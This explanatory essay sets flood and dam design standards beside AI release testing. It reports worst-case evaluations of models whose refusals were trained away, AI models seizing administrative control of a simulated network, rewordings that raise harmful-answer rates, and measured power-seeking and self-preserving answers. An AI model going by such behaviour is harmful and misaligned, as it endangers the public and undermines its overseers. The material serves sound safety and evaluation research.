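The best of these options is 70 cm. If the same dike protected property worth a tenth as much, the expected damage in every row would fall to a tenth, and the cheapest option would be to build nothing. By this reasoning, a country can justify different standards for a city and an island with little property. When Kind wrote in 2014, the legal standards ranged from 1 in 1,250 a year along the upper Rhine and Meuse to 1 in 10,000 a year for the area around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague.

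The calculation supported more protection for that area than the government chose. Van Dantzig thought the standard too lax, and CPB's *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, a later study by the Dutch government's economic institute, reaches the same conclusion. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) identifies a flaw in van Dantzig's solution, which sets the same flood probability after every round of investment. In a growing economy, the same flood does more damage every decade, so the permitted probability has to fall.

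### Stating the chance of failure

The Dutch standard is explicit that the sea may exceed the design level. Critics of the PMP argued that every design has some chance of being exceeded and that engineers should say how large it is. In *Misconceptions in hydrology and their consequences*, Yevjevich (1968) objected that nobody had physical proof that rainfall has a maximum. He thought the idea had discouraged research into the probability of extreme events and might have produced "an unwarranted sense of security" about flood defenses. Myers reports that G. N. Alexander, a design engineer in Melbourne, discussed the definitions of the PMP and their implications in detail in 1965.

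The hydrologist M. A. Benson made this complaint most pointedly in 1973, in a passage that Koutsoyiannis quotes. Benson believed that engineers liked the PMP partly because it "removes responsibility for making important decisions as to degree of risk". He considered the PMP ethically as well as technically flawed, because it implied that the public was virtually free from risk.

A simple calculation supports the critics. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 dams can each withstand a 60,000-year storm but nothing larger, and that storms strike them independently. The chance that any one dam meets a larger storm within a century is about 0.17%, which an engineer might reasonably call virtually no risk. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 dams does is 81%. A regulator responsible for all of them therefore needs to know the probability, even if the engineers at each site feel they can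 do without it.

Yevjevich's claim about research is harder to test. Twenty-six years after he made it, the 1994 committee was still asking for a major research program on extreme rain. That fits his claim, but a shortage of money would explain it equally well.

### Spending where it reduces the most risk

The United States has 16,564 dams whose failure would probably kill people, according to the National Academies, and no government can rebuild all their spillways at once. Under a PMF standard, each dam either passes or fails. Officials can also rank the failing dams by the fraction of the PMP they can handle, but the same fraction represents a rarer storm in some places than in others. The 1985 committee reported that the PMP for 24 hours over ten square miles was between two and six times the 100-year rainfall, depending on the location. Half the PMP may therefore equal the 100-year rainfall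 in one region and three times that depth in another.

With AEPs, officials can compare the dams directly. Imagine that one dam would fail in a 500-year flood and kill 20 people, and another would fail in a 50,000-year flood and kill 400. The expected deaths are 0.04 a year at the first dam and 0.008 at the second, so if repairs cost the same, the first dam should come first even though the other threatens 20 times as many people. (These numbers are illustrative.)

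Biswas (1971), in *Some Thoughts on Estimating Spillway Design Flood*, reviewed design maxima and fitted distributions and concluded that spillway decisions needed a more logical comparison of costs and benefits. The 1985 committee conceded that regulators assigned design standards to classes of dams "somewhat arbitrarily", so people generally did not know whether the standard suited a particular dam. *Dam Safety Policy for Spillway Design Floods*, which surveyed the heads of dam safety in the 50 US states, argues that policies often ignore costs and benefits and probably lead to significant unnecessary spending. But the officials generally did not find the probable maximum flood (PMF) unreasonably conservative. They may have been protecting a familiar rule, or had good reason to distrust the probabilities that would replace it.

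### Uncertainty ranges and new data

A statistician can at least say how uncertain those probabilities are. If the earlier estimates of 238 mm for the 100-year rainfall and 376 mm for the 10,000-year rainfall came from 50 years of data, and the shape were known to be zero, a standard approximation would give 90% ranges of about 210 to 266 mm and 323 to 429 mm, respectively. With 500 independent station-years, the 10,000-year range would shrink to about 359 to 393 mm. Both ranges widen if the analyst must also estimate the shape, and neither accounts for the possibility that the GEV is the wrong curve.

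The US rainfall atlas gives a 90% range for each estimate, but the National Academies note that the current method for estimating probable maximum precipitation (PMP) does not quantify uncertainty. In 2019 the American Nuclear Society replaced the PMP and the probable maximum flood (PMF) in its flood standard for nuclear sites with a probabilistic assessment that accounts for uncertainty.

Each new year of data also lets an analyst refit the curve. A PMP estimate generally changes only when a storm exceeds the existing ones or meteorologists revise their methods. The 1985 committee criticized the statistical approach because its estimates of very rare floods were even more likely than PMP estimates to change as data came in. That is a drawback for a designer who has to commit to a structure, but an estimate that stays the same may be insensitive to evidence that it is wrong.

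Statisticians can also allow the curve to shift as the climate warms. After Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, one team pooled data from stations along the northern Gulf coast to study the highest three-day rainfall total at a long-term station, about 1,043 mm. According to the National Academies, the team estimated its return period at about 9,000 years in the present climate and found that such rain had become four times as likely since 1880. A second team, using a different area and only data since 1950, estimated that Harvey's rainfall had become about ten times as likely. Both teams found that such rain had become more likely, but the difference between their estimates shows how much a probability can depend on which data the analyst includes.

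New data improve rainfall estimates only if someone updates the estimates. In October 2015, rain in South Carolina exceeded the estimated 1,000-year depth at many locations, and 50 dams failed. A year later, rain from Hurricane Matthew again exceeded the 1,000-year depth for a 24-hour period, and 20 more state-regulated dams failed there. We should expect some 1,000-year rainfalls across so many locations, but two such storms in successive years are a good reason to check the curve. In 2024 the National Academies found that the data behind the atlas's estimates still ended in 2000. The PMP for the Carolinas was even older, from a report published in 1978.

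## The case for assuming the worst when releasing an AI model

A hydrologist estimating a 10,000-year storm can start from thousands of station-years of rainfall. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic misuse, so the largest ones begin with a worst-case bound. They assume someone has already defeated the safeguards and measure how much harm that person could do with the model.

### Testing without safeguards

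A model trained to refuse dangerous requests scores badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, whether or not it has the knowledge. Testers therefore use a version that the developer has retrained to comply. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model before and after this retraining. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20%.

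Testers also get advantages that most attackers lack, such as specialist training data or a large computing budget. If testers still can't get dangerous help from the model, a typical attacker probably can't either. Meteorologists reason similarly when they recalculate an old storm's rainfall as if the air had been as moist as possible.

Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. A successful test proves that a model has an ability, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the testers missed the right approach. When results are unclear, a cautious developer therefore treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless the evidence rules that out.

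### When the failure rate matters

A short formula shows why this approach can work without an estimate of the safeguards' failure rate. Let A be the number of serious attempts to cause a catastrophe in a year, and f the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Let s₁ be the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's full help, and s₀ the chance that it succeeds without. If the model doesn't change the number of attempts, the expected number of extra catastrophes a year is:

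A × f × (s₁ − s₀)

A worst-case analysis sets f to 1. If the model gives no useful help, s₁ equals s₀ and the result is zero, regardless of the number of attackers or the strength of the safeguards, so the developer can release the model without knowing f. If the help is substantial, the developer needs strong safeguards, and f is the part of the formula it has the most control over.

Dam regulators make a similar distinction when they classify dams by hazard. They consider who would die if a dam failed, however unlikely the failure, and require the largest spillways only where people live downstream. A capability threshold works like a hazard class because it determines which safeguards an AI model needs.

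### OpenAI's open-weight model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, retrain it and run it privately, where the developer's filters and account bans don't apply. Setting f to 1 is therefore hardly pessimistic for an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers wanted to know how dangerous other people could make it.

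They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then took the role of that attacker, using the company's best training methods to bring the model's refusal rate close to zero and to make it perform as well as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

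OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a more capable model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing.

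The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level hacking contest problems, the improvement was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The researchers also fitted a curve to their results to see what an attacker could achieve by repeated attempts, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional set. They argued that this many attempts might be practical for someone working in private, but would probably deter an intruder who had to stay hidden on a live system.

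OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company released the model partly for this reason and partly because, on most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored about as well.

The two reasons differ in strength. If the tests were good enough, the finding that gpt-oss was below High puts a bound on the harm it can do. The comparison with existing models bounds only the harm this release adds. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each a small step beyond the last, could make open-weight models dangerous without any single release looking like a large change. Their comparison was cautious, though, because they retrained their own model for harm but not the existing models.

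OpenAI's researchers also acknowledge that their training data and tools were limited, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. If their estimate is too low, OpenAI can't undo the release, because nobody can recall published weights. The estimate also has to hold against methods that attackers develop in later years, and open models keep improving. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between leading models and open-weight ones in 2025 and has since found that the gap has narrowed.

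### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below the threshold. Three months earlier, Anthropic had been unable to conclude the same about one of its own models.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Until May 2025, the company released every model under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for ASL-3, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

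In one trial reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The trial was small, and making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan. But Anthropic could no longer say with confidence that the model was safely below the threshold for requiring ASL-3 protections. It released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, while stating that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

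The decision was easier because the safeguards already existed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company started building them while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't require them. Without that preparation, the same doubt would have delayed the release. The precaution was also a relatively small burden, since the protections applied to a narrow range of topics and most users would rarely encounter them.

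Showing that a model has not crossed a capability threshold tends to become harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such judgments were getting harder and "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those judgments alone.

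### The UK's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

By late 2026, some models were capable enough that no one could rule out dangerous abilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical", its highest cybersecurity threshold, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. In an outside test described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

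AISI then tested these models and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practicing attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further instructions.

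| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

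Twelve runs are enough to establish the ability, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, it would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5% of the time. By contrast, showing that a safeguard fails less than once in a million attempts would take about three million tests without a failure. Worst-case testing is attractive in practice partly because a few runs can show that a model is dangerous.

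*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them. One of Windows' stronger defenses was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onward. Contrary to AISI's intent, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most real companies' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services.

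AISI disabled the safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, because the test does not show whether the models could have succeeded against a company that was actively defending itself. AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person steering the model could improve its performance, so in those respects the test was less extreme than a true worst case.

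GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without cyber safeguards and failed every time, so the favorable conditions alone were not enough for a model to succeed. AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on about two weeks before AISI published. The company has trained the Astra models to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Since an Astra model without safeguards can do serious damage, public safety now depends on how often these measures fail.

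### What the developers' frameworks require

The companies' own rules tell them when they need strong safeguards, but are vague about how strong those safeguards must be.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections for these models at least as robust as ASL-3. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists able to design new weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. For these models, Anthropic recommends that developers build safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

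In both cases, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. However, it now recommends this to the whole industry and does not commit to doing it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

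Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose, its executives, its board and an independent trust must all approve the report.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. It must also meet that standard while developing a model rated Critical, whether or not it plans to release it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording would suit any level of danger, so it barely specifies how much protection is required. The criticism is fair, because a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails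 once in a million could both meet the standard, depending on who is judging.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the relevant levels. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

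None of the three companies' standards gives a maximum failure rate for safeguards. Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere, such as in its threshold for automated research, which covers models that could replace all of its researchers at no more than five times the cost. The companies probably omit a maximum failure rate because failure rates are hard to measure, but this leaves outsiders without a figure to check.

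### Why start from the worst case

The lack of a long track record for language models is a strong argument for assuming the worst. Suppose nobody had caused a catastrophe with a language model in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. Solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on p, the yearly probability of a catastrophe, which is useless for a decision.

The models of those four years were also much weaker. A river's past floods help predict its future ones because the river changes little, but developers replace their models every few months. Anyone who had judged the safety of a network like Zero Energy from GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts would have seen only failures, yet the next model succeeded in every completed run. A worst-case test at least measures the model that the developer is about to release.

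The argument from irreversible harm resembles the one US dam safety officials made against relying on average yearly losses. A company can fix an ordinary fault in the next version and block a newly discovered jailbreak within days, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied or stop an epidemic by updating its software. Learning the failure rate from experience is less useful when a single failure may be beyond repair.

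Developers also have little idea how many people will attack. A capable new model may attract people who would otherwise never have tried, whereas building a dam doesn't make storms more frequent. If the model gives attackers no useful help, the developer doesn't need to predict any of this.

That advantage is weaker when the model's help is small. Suppose, for illustration, that a model without safeguards raises an attacker's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. If 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt, the model would cause one extra catastrophe a century on average. If 100,000 people do, it would cause one a year. No practical test of the model would detect an effect this small. A developer who says the help is too small to matter is therefore still guessing at the number of attackers.

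### The cost of caution

A developer that assumes the worst may withhold or restrict a model that would have done far more good than harm. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to critical industry partners because of the cybersecurity risk, so other organizations could not use it to look for flaws in their own systems. By early May, a rival had a model of similar ability. According to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of its hardest hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. Restricting a model gives defenders time to prepare, but the benefit shrinks once attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

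Because attackers are rare, safeguards on a released model can also block many more legitimate requests than dangerous ones. Suppose that one in 100,000 cybersecurity requests comes from a dangerous attacker, and that a filter wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests (both figures are illustrative). The filter would block about 1,000 legitimate requests for every dangerous one it had a chance to stop. Many of the legitimate requests would come from people trying to protect a network, who often need the same information as an attacker. Anthropic reduces this problem by exempting some trusted users from its filters, but it must then make sure that the exemptions don't reach the wrong people.

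Blocking 1,000 harmless requests may be reasonable to guard against a biological weapon that could kill millions, but it is harder to justify for a cyberattack that a company could recover from in a week. A developer who knows only that a model could be dangerous can't tell which restrictions are justified, or whether a stricter filter would prevent one attack a year or one a century. To judge this, the developer needs an estimate of how often the safeguards fail.

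## The case for forecasting rare AI failures from small tests

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a developer can only set an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. That calculation treats all refusals the same. But a model may come much closer to answering one request it refuses than another, and testers can measure the difference. If a few queries in a small test came close to drawing a harmful answer, some of the far larger number sent after release will probably come closer still. Researchers have used these near misses to forecast failures that never occurred in the test.

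Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this general problem, which they called low probability estimation. They estimated how often random inputs would make very small language models choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). To find the true rates, they ran more than four billion inputs through each model, then picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, usually too few for the chosen token to appear even once. Their methods still gave better estimates than plain sampling. The outputs they studied were harmless, but the experiment showed that researchers could check estimates of rates far below what a small direct test can measure.

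### Measuring near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the idea to dangerous requests. They began by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model responds to the query with a given harmful output. The direct way to measure p is to ask the same query many times and count the harmful answers. If 3 answers out of 1,000 are harmful, p is about 0.003. A tester who asked that query only once would almost certainly have recorded it as safe.

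Counting requires many samples when p is small, so in most of their experiments the team instead calculated the chance of one particular harmful answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying those probabilities along an answer gives the chance that the model will produce exactly that answer, so no sampling is needed. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has a 50% chance, p is about one in a million. This method understates the danger, since the model could give the same information in other words, but it let the team measure p for 100,000 queries on each topic.

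They then convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The first logarithm spreads out the small probabilities, so that 10⁻⁶ is as far from 10⁻⁴ as 10⁻⁴ is from 10⁻². The second prevents forecasts of probabilities above 1. Suppose the largest p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. With only the first logarithm, a straight line through those points would reach a probability of 1 at 100,000 queries and 100 at a million. With both, the forecast gets closer to 1 as the number of queries grows but never reaches it.

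### Extending the line

In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents roughly the top 1 in 1,000 of all queries, and the tenth highest represents the top 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line, and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release. They leave out the other 990 scores because typical queries are little help in predicting extreme ones. In a plain-language summary, they compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down.

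To see how the forecast works, take the same illustrative numbers and let two points stand in for the ten. The top 1-in-100 query has a p of 10⁻⁶, and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Largest expected p | Score |
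|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.000001 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.002 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 0.017 | −1.41 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 0.065 | −1.00 |

No query in the test had more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, but the developer should expect the worst of a million queries to have about a 1-in-15 chance.

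The score rises by about 0.41 at every step, just as rainfall on a Gumbel curve rises by about the same depth with each tenfold drop in the annual exceedance probability. Extreme value theory also allows two other kinds of tail, so the straight line could be wrong. Jones and colleagues defend it partly by analogy with training. A language model's average error falls along what looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot as developers train it with more computing power, and searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy is only suggestive, and a better reason to trust the line is that forecasts based on it have been good.

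A forecast from a line through ten points also depends on luck. If the top query in the example had a p of 0.00003 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 0.065 to about 0.012.

### Three measures of risk

Developers can use the line to forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among all the queries after release. In the example, it is 0.065 for a million queries. It matters because an attacker who finds that query can repeat it. Ten tries would give a 49% chance of at least one harmful answer, unless the developer noticed and cut the attacker off.

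Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts only queries that draw the harmful answer fairly reliably. To forecast it, the developer reads the line in reverse, from the threshold to the number of queries needed to reach it. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would have a p above 0.1.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every query once:

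aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for the probability of at least one failure, with a different p for each query. Total risk can be high even when every query looks safe, because small chances of failure add up over many queries.

In the worked example, the same line implies that a million queries would produce about 1.3 harmful answers on average, with a 73% chance of at least one. More than 90% of those expected failures come from the rarest 1 in 1,000 queries, which a 1,000-query test barely samples.

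### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on 19 dangerous topics, ten in chemistry and nine in biology. For each topic, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, then measured p on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They divided the queries into small sets for testing and larger sets to simulate deployment. For worst-query risk, the test sets held 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets held 10,000 to 90,000. For aggregate risk, they reused queries to simulate deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

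As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and used it to predict the extremes. They call this the log-normal method because it treats −ln p as log-normally distributed. The next table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Error with the fitted line | Error with the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
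| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 5,000) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 300) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because, for behavior frequency, the team measured the chance of one telling word in the answer. Whole answers rarely had a p high enough to cross the thresholds. The line still beat the baseline in all three rows. On behavior frequency, the baseline got worse as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, probably because most of the extra queries were typical and pulled the bell curve towards the middle of the data.

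Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of 50 on average, but most were much closer. Across all the combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The team also reports 86%, but only for misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000.

If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. But the average error in p itself was below 0.02, so in most of the huge misses both the forecast and the true value must have been tiny, such as one in a trillion and one in a billion. A developer could tolerate an error like that for a single query, but not always for a billion queries a day.

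Larger tests reduced the average error for worst-query risk, from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Deployment size made surprisingly little difference. With 1,000 test queries, the error was about 1.3 for a deployment of 10,000 queries and 1.2 for one of 90,000. The figure for 90,000 rests on less data, because 100,000 queries can supply only one deployment set of that size per topic.

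For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. The fitted line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate it. That is the safer error, although it can also delay a useful model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later proposed a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

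In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues came closer to measuring what a developer would want to know. They put up to 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampled 100 or 500 answers to each, and counted the answers that appeared to contain useful instructions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the test would have given an error of a factor of three. In cases where every test query had a p below 0.5 but a later one exceeded it, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. The probabilities were much larger than in the main experiment, which makes close forecasts easier, but the result suggests that the pattern also holds when the answer isn't fixed.

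They also tried the method on behavior nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different sets of background instructions and measured how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. On single questions, the line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the team combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well, so the line's advantage depends on what the tester measures.

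In all these experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. One model wrote them all from the same instructions, and the test queries were chosen at random. The results show that a small sample can predict failures in a similar sample up to about a thousand times larger, but not that it can predict failures on queries from attackers who adapt to the model.

### Sampling a less safe model

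A forecast is only as good as the elicitation probabilities behind it. Calculating the chance of one fixed answer is cheap but misses every other harmful answer, while sampling real answers is expensive when harm is rare. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost of sampling. Their repeated-sampling experiment on 313 harmful requests shows why the cost matters:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | With at least one in 10,000 tries |
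|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after one try per request but were ten percentage points apart after 10,000, so a short test can give the wrong ranking. But 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests is more than three million answers per model, and few testers can afford to generate and check that many for every new version.

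The team's solution is importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They sample answers from a less safe version of the same model, which gives harmful answers often, and then correct for having used the wrong model. To make the correction, they weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the less safe one:

weight = (probability under the original model) ÷ (probability under the less safe model)

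They add up the weights of the harmful answers and divide by the total number of answers sampled. Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer, and the less safe version gives it 20% of the time and the original 0.01% of the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.2, or 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the less safe version, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate for the original. If they sampled the original 500 times instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

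A real model can give many harmful answers, each with its own weight. The method works well when the less safe version gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the original, only more often. If it rarely gives an answer that the original is relatively likely to give, most samples will miss that answer and the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for versions that were less safe but still close to the original.

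They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri have since reported needing up to 30 times fewer rollouts on one small model. They measured how often less safe versions of the model failed and extended the trend to the original. This did better than importance sampling in their tests.

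These more efficient methods make it possible to estimate the rates of some rare failures, but the estimates are harder to check. Angell's team compared its results with 10,000 plain samples per request, which is enough to confirm a rate of one in 1,000 fairly well but gives almost no information about a rate of one in a billion. Some of the team's estimates are far lower than that. They may be right, because the mathematics is sound for any rate, but nobody has verified them by counting failures.

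The estimates also depend on who decides what counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues used another language model as the judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail once in 10,000 answers. To measure a failure rate of one in a million, testers need either a judge that makes this mistake far less than once in a million answers or people to check every answer it labels harmful.

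The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers do not. The team tested it on small models that answered a single question without reasoning first. They describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations, but lacked the computing power to try.

### How much wording matters

Angell and colleagues also used their lower-compute estimates to measure how much p depends on phrasing. They had a language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from an estimated 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

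The team checked some of these estimates by plain sampling. For 100 of the requests, they drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated risk:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | With the riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A tester who measures one wording of a request therefore learns little about how safely the model handles that request. Ordinary users will phrase it in thousands of ways, and some will use a risky wording by accident. The useful quantity is the distribution of p across many wordings, which Jones's method extrapolates.

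As a first step, Angell and colleagues split their 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% to predict the worst query in the other 70%, and found a good match. This was an easy test because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, and rewordings of the same request would usually have ended up in both. The team also based its prediction directly on the values it had measured. This method assigns zero probability to any query riskier than those in the test, so it cannot replace a fitted line when the deployment is much larger than the test. But the two methods work well together, because importance sampling can supply accurate probabilities for real harmful answers and a fitted line can extend them to larger deployments.

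### Proven lower bounds

Both methods produce estimates, which can be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) looked for provable limits on the probability that a model would answer a single fixed query harmfully.

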